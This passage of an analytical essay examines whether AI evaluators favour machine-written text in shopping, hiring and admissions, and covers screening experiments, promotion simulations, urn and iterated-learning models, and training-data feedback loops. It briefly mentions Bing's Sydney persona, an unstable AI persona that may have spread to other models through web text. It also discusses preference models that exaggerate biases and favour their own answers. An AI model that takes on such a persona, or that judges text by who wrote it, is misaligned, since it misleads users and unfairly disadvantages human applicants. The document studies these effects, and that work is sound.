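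The controls include length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. These are reasonable stand-ins for quality but can't replace human readers. The researchers recruited 18 people to judge summaries, but only three judged each comparison, and each person saw 30 pairs. The human baseline is therefore even less certain here than in the PNAS study.

More seriously, the two summaries often contain different facts. One applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4 Turbo's version mentions a degree, fluency in two languages and high customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. A screener that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the second, whoever wrote it.

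Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another test by having the models reword the human summaries without adding or removing facts. Based on the published coefficients, GPT-4o's bias falls to about 49%, and the range for the six models falls to 47–69%. The models would still choose the machine-worded summary 74% to 84% of the time, which is close to the high value of 0.78 from the product tests. Missing facts explain a good part of the preference in some models, but wording alone still has a strong effect.

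The researchers call this self-preference, and they warn that applicants benefit from using the same model as the employer, but the evidence for that benefit is weaker. After the quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's only 56% of the time and over Llama's only 58%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama had no clear preference. In the rewording test, GPT-4o preferred both of the other models' versions to its own. An applicant may therefore get most of the advantage from any good model, as Żatuchin's analysis of the product tests would suggest. A direct test would have each screener choose between a human summary and one by another company's model, but Xu and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

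#### From pairs to a short list

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting for interviews. They pooled both versions of five applicants' summaries, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B chose four of the ten, with no information about the job beyond the summaries. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations. Without bias, each kind of summary would get two of the four places on average. Applicants with a machine-written summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

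If this figure is a ratio of the two chances, machine-written summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. But it may be a difference in shares, because Xu and colleagues give no formula and their chart treats zero as the neutral value. Machine-written summaries would then have taken 2.5 to 3.2 places. Both ranges show a smaller advantage than the paired test would suggest, since preferences as strong as those three models showed in pairs would have given machine-written summaries about 3.3 to 3.5 places if applied to the whole list.

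The figure from paired comparisons doesn't carry over to short lists. Both summaries in a pair describe the same person and differ only in presentation, so even a slight bias toward machine-written prose can decide nearly every comparison. On a short list, the applicants differ too, and a machine-written summary of a weak applicant may compete with a human-written summary of a strong one.

Even if a model picks the machine-written version in 91% of pairs about the same person, that rate alone isn't enough to work out how many places machine-written applications would take on a short list. Suppose the model's score for the same text varies at random by a tenth as much as scores vary between applicants. A bonus for machine wording of only 0.19 standard deviations would then produce the 91% rate, but a machine-written application would beat a different applicant's human-written one just 55%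 of the time. If the random variation were half as large as the differences between applicants, the bonus would have to be 0.95 standard deviations, and the machine-written application would beat the other applicant's 73% of the time.

The simulation gives a better estimate. If the 23% to 60% is a relative difference and four in ten applications get through, machine-written applications score about 0.21 to 0.48 standard deviations higher on average than human-written ones. With the same gap, an employer who took only the top 1% would choose machine-written applications 1.8 to 3.7 times as often.

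The gap would probably be smaller in practice. A real screener can also read the applicant's work history and the job description, so the summary would have less influence on the decision. These models are several generations old. I trust the direction of the result more than any of these ratios.

#### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the bias, testing both on the summaries that the models had written from the full résumés. In the first, they instructed the screener to judge only the content of the text, and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the second, the screener and two small Llama models with little or no bias each voted, and the majority decided.

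| Screener | Original bias | With the instruction | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction requires no extra resources and worked well for Llama, but GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time. Majority voting was more reliable, though the three models would still choose the machine-written summary about 62% to 65% of the time, slightly above the middle value of 0.60.

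Majority voting may also make the panel worse at identifying strong applicants, which these figures don't measure. If coin flips replaced the two small models, they would agree half of the time and settle the matter at random, and GPT-4o would decide the rest. That would cut the bias from 82% to 41%, but it would also halve GPT-4o's ability to distinguish a strong applicant from a weak one. The small models may be better than coins, but an employer should check whether the panel still finds good applicants before adopting it. A more direct approach would be to score the facts in a résumé and leave out the summary.

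### How much hiring AI decides

AI probably influences hiring far more than shopping, although the available surveys are dated. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a company that sells résumé tools, in which seven in ten companies expected to use AI in hiring in 2025. Resume Builder also reported that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Both figures have probably risen since, but they count companies rather than applications, and "AI" can include older software that searches for keywords and doesn't score polished prose higher.

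Human review may not reduce q by much. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose applicants after seeing recommendations from a racially biased AI. When the bias was severe, they made the same choices as the AI around 90% of the time, though some of that agreement would have happened anyway, as with the lamp shoppers. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with good or bad qualities. Reviewers might be even less likely to correct a preference for machine prose, because few people expect it and writing style isn't a legally protected characteristic.

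To estimate q roughly, suppose AI makes the first cut alone at 21% of employers. Another 25% give their recruiters an AI ranking, and the recruiters follow it 80% of the time. If all employers hire the same number of people, q is 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 41%. If keyword filters make half of the automatic rejections, q for language models falls to about 30%. Both figures are far above the 5% estimated for shopping, but they apply only to the first cut. The delegated share of final job offers is surely much lower.

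### Repeated promotions

A rejected applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose each application leads to an interview 10% of the time for people who write with AI and 8% of the time for people who write for themselves. After 20 applications to employers who judge independently, 12% of the first group and 19% of the second would still have no interview. The second group would mostly just have to send about a quarter more applications to get the same number of interviews. If every employer used the same screener and it always gave the same verdict, 90% of the first group and 92% of the second would never get an interview, a gap of two percentage points instead of seven. Shared screeners are very bad for the individuals they reject, but they don't necessarily make group differences larger.

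Small differences can grow when the result of one selection determines who enters the next. *Male–Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996), the best-known demonstration, simulated a company with eight levels that started with equal numbers of men and women. As people left, those with the highest evaluations moved up to replace them, and men's evaluations were slightly too high. Women eventually held 29% of the top-level jobs when gender explained 5% of the variance in evaluations, and 35% when it explained only 1%.

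A gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the application example, explains 1% of the variance. At the top of the simulated company, that gap left nearly two men for every woman. Each round of promotions also changed the pool for the next. For example, fewer women at the third level meant fewer women to consider for the fourth.

Two of the three researchers later tested the idea in simulated companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007, *Simulating Gender Stratification*). Women did better in the smaller companies, where fewer promotions separate the bottom from the top. But even when gender explained 5% of the variance in evaluations, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the 17% the researchers were trying to reproduce, so biased evaluations alone did not account for that figure.

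The results were more extreme when bias combined with another disadvantage. In one version, the company divided its jobs into line jobs, which are part of the core business, and staff jobs, which support it. This division alone reduced the share of women among chief executives to 25–30%. Adding the 5% bias reduced that share to 5% in large companies, 8% in medium ones and 10% in small ones. A preference for machine-written text might similarly do the most harm to people who already have another disadvantage, such as applying in a second language without access to a good model.

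Du and colleagues replaced the general bias in evaluations with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for successful projects. On average, men gained about 3% more credit from a success than women did. After 20 rounds of promotion, men dominated the upper levels. The most frequent biases contributed most to this outcome, even though each instance was small. Special projects counted three times as much as ordinary ones, and men were more likely to get them, but these projects were too rare to change the balance at every level. The women who reached the top had better records than the men at that level, because they had needed more successes to get there.

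This result suggests that an employer worried about machine preference should first check routine uses of AI, such as scoring weekly reports or summarising performance reviews. A model that scores an employee's reports every week for ten years could rate her slightly too low hundreds of times, while a résumé screener could do so only a few times.

#### The replication

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that a large male advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. It also requires the average difference between men's and women's ratings to stay constant, both groups' ratings to be equally spread out, and people to leave the company at random and at a low, steady rate.

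The result is hard to apply to AI because the effect takes decades to build up. If a company promotes people once a year, 20 rounds take 20 years, and no employer will use the same language model for that long. The preference could still last if successive models inherit it, but that would need separate evidence.

Departures limit how long an advantage can build up. Meldgin and colleagues found that the bias accumulates less when more people leave and when departures depend more on performance. In many companies, poor performers are more likely to lose their jobs and strong performers are more likely to get better offers, so assuming random departures is convenient but not very realistic.

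The researchers also found that a difference in spread between groups can often matter more than a difference in averages. In the short-list example, suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's scores are spread 10% more widely. If the employer takes half of the applicants, both groups do equally well. If it takes only the top 1%, the group with the wider spread gets about 1.8 times as many places as the other, slightly more than it would get from a 0.2 advantage in average score.

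This could work against machine-written text. If applications written by the same few models resemble one another, their scores may vary less. Suppose they score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than human-written ones, but with a spread 10% smaller. They would be about 1.2 times as likely to get through when half of all applications do, but only 1.1 times as likely when 5% do. When only 1% get through, human-written applications would do slightly better. A preference for machine-written text might therefore help people pass a generous first screen but not win a very competitive prize. Xu and colleagues tested a list that took four in ten, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

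A woman in these simulations has the same disadvantage in every round of her career, but an applicant who learns that the screener prefers machine prose can use a model to write the next application. As in the lamp market, the losses then fall mainly on people who don't switch, including those who never find out why they lost. Machine-written applications become more common because the disadvantage is easy to escape.

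### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists disagree about how much weight to give simulations like these, and the dispute goes back to an argument about baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Robert Abelson calculated how much of the variance in the result of a single turn at bat skill explains. If batters average 0.270 hits per turn and their skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.025, the variance in skill is 0.025², or 0.000625, and the variance in a single result is 0.270 × 0.730, or about 0.197. Skill therefore explains only about 0.3% of the variance. Over a season of 500 turns, much of the luck averages out, and skill explains about 61% of the variance in players' averages.

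In Abelson's example, which is often cited to show that small effects grow, the skill difference never changes. A batter who is 2.5 percentage points better in one turn is still 2.5 points better after 500, although luck has less influence on the overall result. Similarly, an assistant that picks machine-written listings 53% of the time won't reach 60% by making more choices. The difference itself can grow only if one decision affects the next, as promotions do in the company simulations.

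Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict discrimination only weakly. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) argues more broadly that a weak relationship can still have large consequences if it affects many people at once or the same person many times. In a reply published the same year, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues called the social significance of these effects unknown. Results differed widely between studies, and in their view the evidence did not establish that the effects would add up as the argument required. Oswald and Mitchell later worked with Meldgin on the replication, which tested a similar doubt in a simulation.

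*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) takes a more optimistic view of small effects. It proposes that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but could matter in the fairly short run, and that one of 0.10 could matter more. If the two groups are the same size, the 0.2 gap in the short-list example corresponds to a correlation of 0.10, or 1% of the variance. The preference of about 53% in the lamp market corresponds to a correlation of 0.05, so both biases could matter by this standard.

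Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) warned in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* that psychologists risked treating every small effect as potentially important. An effect may grow when it repeats, but other processes can counteract it, such as people getting used to its cause or changing their behaviour in response. Researchers who expect an effect to accumulate therefore need to explain how and consider what might cancel it. In hiring, for example, polished applications could lose their advantage if employers stop trusting them.

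Both sides agree that a tiny bias can matter when it recurs often and keeps the same direction. The disadvantage compounds only if the loser also starts the next round in a worse position and nothing makes up for the loss in between. The two sides disagree about how often these conditions hold outside a simulation, and about who has to prove it. I think the critics are right that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a large cumulative effect, because the same small bias can lead to almost any outcome depending on the conditions.

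Automated screening meets the first condition, since a single model can judge millions of applications. All the larger models that Xu and colleagues tested were biased in the same direction, but it is unclear whether this will hold over several generations of models. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that one loss leads to another. Someone who misses an interview may get a similar job a month later, in which case little disadvantage accumulates. But if they take a worse job, or stay unemployed long enough to put off the next employer, their next application is weaker, and even an unbiased screener would rank it lower. Researchers could find out how often this happens by randomly offering some job seekers help from a model, then comparing their jobs and pay several years later with those of job seekers who weren't offered it.

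## Feedback from past success, imitation and training data

A job applicant who loses once may start the next application in a weaker position, and a text's past wins and losses can also affect its later chances. In the share models used earlier, machine-written text had the same advantage in every round. That advantage would grow if selectors favoured whatever had already sold well, if writers learned their style from the texts that won, or if AI companies trained new models on those texts.

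### Popularity

The best-known experiment on popularity is Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. To let the same market develop eight separate times, the researchers divided this larger group into eight "worlds" that all started from zero downloads, and showed visitors only the counts from their own world.

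Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. It was also harder to predict, because a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than chance differences between visitors would explain. Both effects were stronger in a second run, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

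In the lamp market, a sales ranking could spread an assistant's preference to shoppers who never use an assistant. If the assistant's early picks push a machine-written listing up the ranking, people who browse for themselves will see that listing first. The share of purchases delegated to the assistant would then understate its influence.

Feedback of this kind doesn't necessarily keep growing, though. Each world had about 700 visitors, and Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end, so more visitors would probably not have changed the results much. They expected stronger effects in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and far more products. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, tested false popularity by swapping the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular and popular songs looked unpopular.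 For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured the effect of a single early vote. On a news site where readers rate one another's comments, they gave randomly chosen comments a false upvote or downvote and left others unaltered. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Compared with unaltered comments, those given a false upvote were 32% more likely to be upvoted by the next reader, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. False downvotes made no lasting difference on average, because enough readers corrected them. According to MIT News, upvotes led to more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT or general news.

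Readers could correct downvotes on a comment only because they still saw it. Sellers who unfairly lose an early sale may have less chance of a similar correction, because few people see a listing that drops to the fifth page of results.

Both experiments kept the songs and comments fixed, but sellers change their listings in response to what sells. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had 1,008 people both choose and create images. Each participant saw the 12 latest images in a market, picked one, changed up to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. Participants aimed to make an image that later participants would pick. The researchers ran 128 markets for 60 generations each, and in half of them participants could see how often others had picked each image.

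Popularity counts raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.61 to 0.69. The images in a market also became more alike. When people saw the counts, they made smaller changes, extended existing patterns more often and turned the image into something different less often. If the best-selling lamp listings happen to be machine-written, sellers may likewise exaggerate whatever makes those listings distinctive.

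People mostly used the counts where they would otherwise have chosen at random. They relied on the images themselves about as often as before, so popularity may add to a selector's existing preference without weakening it. For the first 48 generations, images in the markets with counts were less attractive and less creative, but the gap then shrank and may have reversed. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that small changes slow improvement at first and later protect good images from damage. Participants never learned how their own images had done, and sellers who do know might respond differently. Earlier studies of Twitter found no such popularity bias.

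Shopping agents respond to similar signals, such as the "Overall Pick" label in the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. If a shop gives that label to its best sellers, the agents' slight preference for machine-written text could raise a listing's sales enough to earn it the label, which would then increase sales far more than the wording did.

### Luck and bias in an urn

A simple urn model helps distinguish early luck from a steady preference. The urn starts with one red ball for a machine-written lamp listing and one blue ball for a human-written listing of the same lamp. Each shopper draws a ball at random, buys the lamp from that listing, and returns the ball with another of the same colour, so each sale makes that listing more likely to sell again.

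Without any bias, the machine-written listing's share after 1,000 sales is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In two markets out of five, one of the listings has more than 80% of the sales, although the lamps are identical and nobody prefers either description. The share hardly moves after that, because each new sale is a small fraction of the total. This lock-in is due to luck and favours the human-written listing as often as the machine-written one, so the average share over many markets stays at 50%.

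Now suppose each red ball is 2% more likely to be drawn than each blue one. The first shopper picks the machine-written listing 50.5% of the time. Averaged over many markets, that listing's share is about 52% after 1,000 sales and between 54% and 55% after a million, so feedback turns a half-point advantage into one of more than four points. But after 1,000 sales, the machine-written listing is ahead in only about 53% of markets, so a category full of machine-written bestsellers is weak evidence of bias. A researcher would need well over a thousand separate markets to reliably distinguish an average of 52% from 50%.

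The same 2% bias has a much larger effect in the pool model, where producers replace every text in each round. The odds then grow by 2% per round, which takes machine-written text from 50% to 80% of the market in 70 rounds. In the urn model, total sales would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the bias alone to produce the same shift, because every old sale still counts and each 2% gain in the odds requires total sales to grow 2.7-fold.

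The effect of a small bias therefore depends on how far back a ranking counts past sales. A site that ranks lamps by all-time sales resembles the urn, and its early winners tend to stay on top whoever wrote their listings. If it ranks them by last month's sales, early luck fades and a steady preference can affect the ranking again each month. Feedback can also be stronger than in the urn. If a listing with twice the sales of another were four times as likely to make the next sale, one of the two would eventually make nearly every sale, and a 2% bias would only slightly change each listing's chance of being the one that did.

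### Learning from the previous learner

Writers also pass on what they have read. A new seller learns how a listing should sound from existing listings, and later sellers learn from hers. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) calls this *iterated learning*, in which people acquire a behaviour by observing others who acquired it the same way. Linguists use the idea to explain why languages are so regular. When people learn this way, a weak bias in each learner can produce a strong pattern in the population.

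Suppose writers use either a plain or a polished style. Each newcomer starts with a slight expectation, 51% to 49%, that the polished style is normal. She then reads two texts by her predecessor, who uses his preferred style 95% of the time. If both texts are in the same style, she has good evidence that he prefers it. If there is one of each, the evidence is balanced and she is left with her initial expectation.

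If newcomers always adopt the style that seems more probable, about 97.5% of writers are polished in the long run. A plain writer produces at least one polished text about 10% of the time, and one is enough to make the next writer polished. A polished writer has a plain successor only if both of his texts happen to be plain, which occurs 0.25% of the time. Raising the initial expectation from 51% to 60% would not change the result, because the expectation matters only when the evidence is balanced.

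Newcomers might instead *sample*, choosing each style with a probability equal to their confidence that it is right. After seeing one text of each kind, they would choose the polished style 51% of the time instead of always. In the long run, exactly 51% of writers use the polished style, so passing it on adds nothing to the original bias.

The effect of a bias also depends on how many texts newcomers read. If they read three instead of two, the evidence is never balanced, and newcomers who always adopt the more probable style end up split evenly between the styles. A weak bias has a strong effect only if the evidence is often balanced enough for the bias to decide the outcome.

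*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) reports the same contrast in a model of grammar. The model's artificial languages had four meanings, each belonging to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to regular or irregular patterns. A language was fully regular if all four meanings shared a class. Learners started with a weak preference for regularity, which gave fully regular languages a combined probability of only 2.3%. The table shows how common these languages became after many generations, based on sums of the probabilities in the paper.

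| How learners choose a language | Examples each learner sees | Fully regular languages |
|---|---|---|
| By sampling | Any number | 2.3% |
| Most probable | 10 | 58% |
| Most probable | 6 | 70% |
| Most probable | 3 | 84% |

Learners who see fewer examples have more gaps to fill, and they fill them according to their bias. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths developed the model further in 2007. Kirby recounts that the languages that emerged in that version depended on whether learners had a bias, but not on how strong it was.

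Language models fall somewhere between learners who sample options according to their probability and learners who always choose the most probable one. When they write, they usually sample each word, but developers often adjust the settings so that likely words come up even more often. A model that has to recommend one of two lamps is closer to the second kind of learner. Models also learn from enormous amounts of text, so a weak bias should have little effect on common subjects. The effect could be stronger for kinds of writing with few human examples.

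Experiments with people also suggest that gaps in the evidence matter. Kirby describes a study in which each participant reproduced the previous participant's drawing. The drawings became steadily simpler when people drew from memory, but stayed complex when they could look at the original while drawing. A seller who rewrites her listing with a rival's page open may preserve that page's quirks, while one who works from a general impression is more likely to fall back on her own habits. If she asks a model to rewrite the listing, the model's habits fill the gaps instead.

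Repeated transmission doesn't always amplify biases. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) found that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate over repeated transmission, but that the opposite can also happen. A researcher therefore can't infer how biased individual writers are from how uniform their writing has become, or the reverse.

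### People who learn from a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to other people. Fifty participants each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

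A new group of participants judged similar sets, saw the program's answer each time and could change their own. Their answers before seeing the program's were "more sad" about 51% of the time at the start and 61% by the last block of trials, so they had learned the bias rather than just deferring to the program. The bias didn't grow when people took the program's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the program disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. The program had more influence both because its answers were more consistent and because participants knew it was an AI.

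The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same three-point bias, it reproduced the bias without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time, like the writers who always adopt the more probable style. If nothing in the faces predicts the answer, always giving the more common one is the best strategy, and it is right 53% of the time.

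Shoppers' choices between two nearly identical lamps are probably also close to random. If shoppers picked the polished description 53% of the time, a model trained to predict their choices might pick it far more often. If the rate rose from 53% to 65%, as it did in the experiment, machine-written text would grow from 10% to half of the market in 8 rounds of paired contests instead of 38.

That calculation only shows how much amplification could matter. The program was much simpler than a language model, and half a second is very little time to judge 12 faces. The experiment also covered only one cycle, because the researchers didn't train another program on the second group's answers. That group's bias was slightly smaller than the program's, so it is unclear whether a second cycle would have increased the bias further.

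In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many moving dots were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them, which suggests that they may not notice an assistant changing their idea of good writing. To test a real product, they also asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

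### Chosen texts as training data

Selected texts are also more likely to end up in the next model's training data, because people quote and copy them, search engines show them more often, and companies that collect text from the web gather the copies. A writing model trained on these texts would produce more text like them, and a selecting model trained on them might favor them more strongly.

The spread of Bing's Sydney persona to other companies' models may be an example of model output returning through the web, since those models could have learned the persona from what people wrote about it. But a model that has read plenty of fiction about unstable machines might behave the same way without having read about Sydney, and nobody compared it with a model trained on the same data without those stories. AI companies also began adjusting their products to suppress the persona, so a pattern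 can return through training data and still not spread to users.

The effect on writing models is easier to calculate. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses models trained partly on the outputs people preferred from earlier models. If a single model learns only from its own selected output and copies that output's mix of styles exactly, each generation of training works like a round of paired contests. If a selector comparing two outputs prefers a certain style 60% of the time, the model would eventually use only that style.

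Adding human text can prevent this. Suppose the style makes up 10% of human writing, and half of each generation's training data is human text that never changes. The model's use of the style would then settle at only about 12%. If human text made up a tenth of the data, the model's use of the style would settle at about 55%. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that two models that learn from each other both settle into a stable state if they are trained on enough unchanging real data. Text from the web is less dependable for this purpose, because its human share changes as machine-written text accumulates.

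Having several models also makes the outcome less predictable. Earlier work found that selection by people steadily moves a single isolated model towards their preferences. Zhang and colleagues show that when models also train on one another's output, more selection for one model can have less effect than expected, or even move it away from what its own users want. The same mathematics applies if the selector is a model instead of a person.

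*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) describes a feedback loop that doesn't require a biased selector. In its model, an AI fills in whatever users leave unsaid with its estimate of what people typically want, which pulls the results towards the average. If the next AI's estimate is based on those results, variety could shrink with every generation, which the paper calls a "death spiral" of homogenization. The result is theoretical and assumes that every user works with the AI.

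In Zhang and colleagues' framework, selectors' preferences stay fixed while the writing models change. *Generative Ghost* (2025) tests whether training can change a selector's preferences, using videos instead of text. The researchers trained retrieval models, which find videos that match a description, on sets with different shares of AI-made videos. When the share was 20%, the models ranked AI-made videos considerably higher than they did after training on real videos alone, and the bias grew as the share rose to 40%, 60% and 80%. Training on real videos alone reduced the models' initial bias.

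These results support the idea that a selector's preference for machine-made material can grow with the amount of it in the training data. But they cover only one step of training, and the researchers set the share of AI-made videos, so the selector's own choices never fed back into the data. In a full test, a model would choose between human and machine texts, and researchers would train its successor on the chosen texts and measure the machine-preference rate in every generation. They would also need a control that uses randomly chosen training texts.

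Models may have such a preference because machine-written text is easy for them to predict. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts a hypothesis that text retrieval models treat predictability as a sign of relevance. If that is right, training on more machine-written text would make similar text even more predictable, and so the next selector would be more likely to choose it.

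Training on people's choices can also distort a selector's preferences. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how preference models respond to particular features of an answer, and found that their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. It traces the problem to slight regularities in the training data that the models exaggerate, as Glickman and Sharot's program did with sad faces. Developers who measure such a bias can reduce it by adding examples in which the better answer lacks the favoured feature. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training affect how much a model favours its own answers.

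Successive versions of commercial models provide some indirect evidence. In the test by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-0324 hardly favoured its own answers, scoring 0.02, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23. However, many things change between versions, and the test measured preference for a model's own answers, not for machine-written text in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, so if a company trained its next model on texts that Claude had chosen, Claude's style might become less common.

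## Reactions that weaken or reverse the shift

Feedback can enlarge a small preference, but writers, employers, readers and AI companies also react to it. In paired contests, machine-written text gains market share only while the effective rate, qp + (1 − q)h, is above 0.5. A reaction can slow or reverse the shift by lowering p, h or q. It can also change whom producers copy, so that winning contests no longer makes a type of text more common.

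### When every applicant uses a model

Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for one job, and a model picks one applicant from the whole pool. If p is 0.60, the model is 1.5 times as likely to pick a given machine-written application as a given human-written one.

| Applicants who use a model | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
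| 5 | 12% | 8% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The first applicant to use a model raises their chance of being selected by more than four percentage points. Once all ten use one, nobody has an advantage and every application is in the model's style, as with the ten lamp sellers. Each applicant still has a reason to keep using the model, because going back to writing alone would leave them with only a 6.9% chance. The selector's p is still 0.60, but it no longer affects the result because there are no human-written applications left to reject.

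If each of the ten applicants pays $20 a month for a model, together they spend $200 a month and have the same chances as before. Laurito and colleagues warn about this expense, which they call a "gate tax". They consider it unjust to the people who pay as well as to those who can't, because the money only buys protection from a flaw in the selector. They also suggest that the people with the least access to good models may face the strongest bias. That would happen if models partly react to signs of a writer's class or ethnicity that machine prose lacks, but their data can't show whether models do this.

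In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, launched a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. It was available only to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month, while the next cheaper plan cost $4.99. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimate that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer from about 7.4% to 7.8%, but this result did not hold in their robustness checks. Sales of the eligible plans hardly changed after the launch, so few workers seem to have upgraded for the tool.

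How much applicants gain by paying for a model now depends on how much better it is than a free one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Letters by the two small models that anyone can run free on a laptop scored lowest. When evaluators saw only the letters, those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below average for the same candidate, and those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 above. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst pairing of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker candidates who used a better writing model.

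Most people without a subscription would use the free version of a commercial chatbot rather than a small model on a laptop, so their disadvantage is probably smaller than these results suggest. A model's price and newness are also poor guides to how well its letters will do. GPT-4o-mini's letters beat those of the newer GPT-5-mini when evaluators saw only the letters, but lost to them when evaluators also saw the CV.

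Applicants also have little reason to pay for the same model as the employer. Żatuchin found no detectable bonus for a matching model in the product tests, and the bonus in this study was small. The largest was for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, but the evaluators as a group also scored those letters 0.10 points above average.

### When evaluators discount good writing

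Employers used to learn something about applicants from good writing, because a careful letter takes effort and able workers find it easier to produce. Economists call this a *signal*. A tool that makes careful letters easy for everyone to write should weaken the signal, and two studies of Freelancer.com found that employers soon gave it less weight.

Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs from January to September 2023. They measured how closely each cover letter was tailored by the distinctive words it shared with the job post. Before the tool arrived, workers whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were 17% more likely to get the job. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, and its link to job offers disappeared. The drop came within a month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site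 before, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who wrote their own letters lost out too. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others, though ChatGPT may have been used for some of those. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which is sensible but makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

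In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found the same decline on the site using a different measure. Before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more customised helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. That advantage later fell sharply.

An employer who ignores letters has an h of 0.5, because a machine-written letter then wins no more often than a human-written one. Some evaluators mark down text that sounds machine-written, which can push h below 0.5. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found signs of this in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. The programme prohibited AI-written essays, but in 2025 a commercial detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. It had flagged almost none before ChatGPT's release, so false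 alarms can't explain the increase.

The availability of AI improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. For a typical user, who submitted 2.3 such essays, this adds up to about 3.5 points. After adjusting for essay quality, the penalty was about 6 points.

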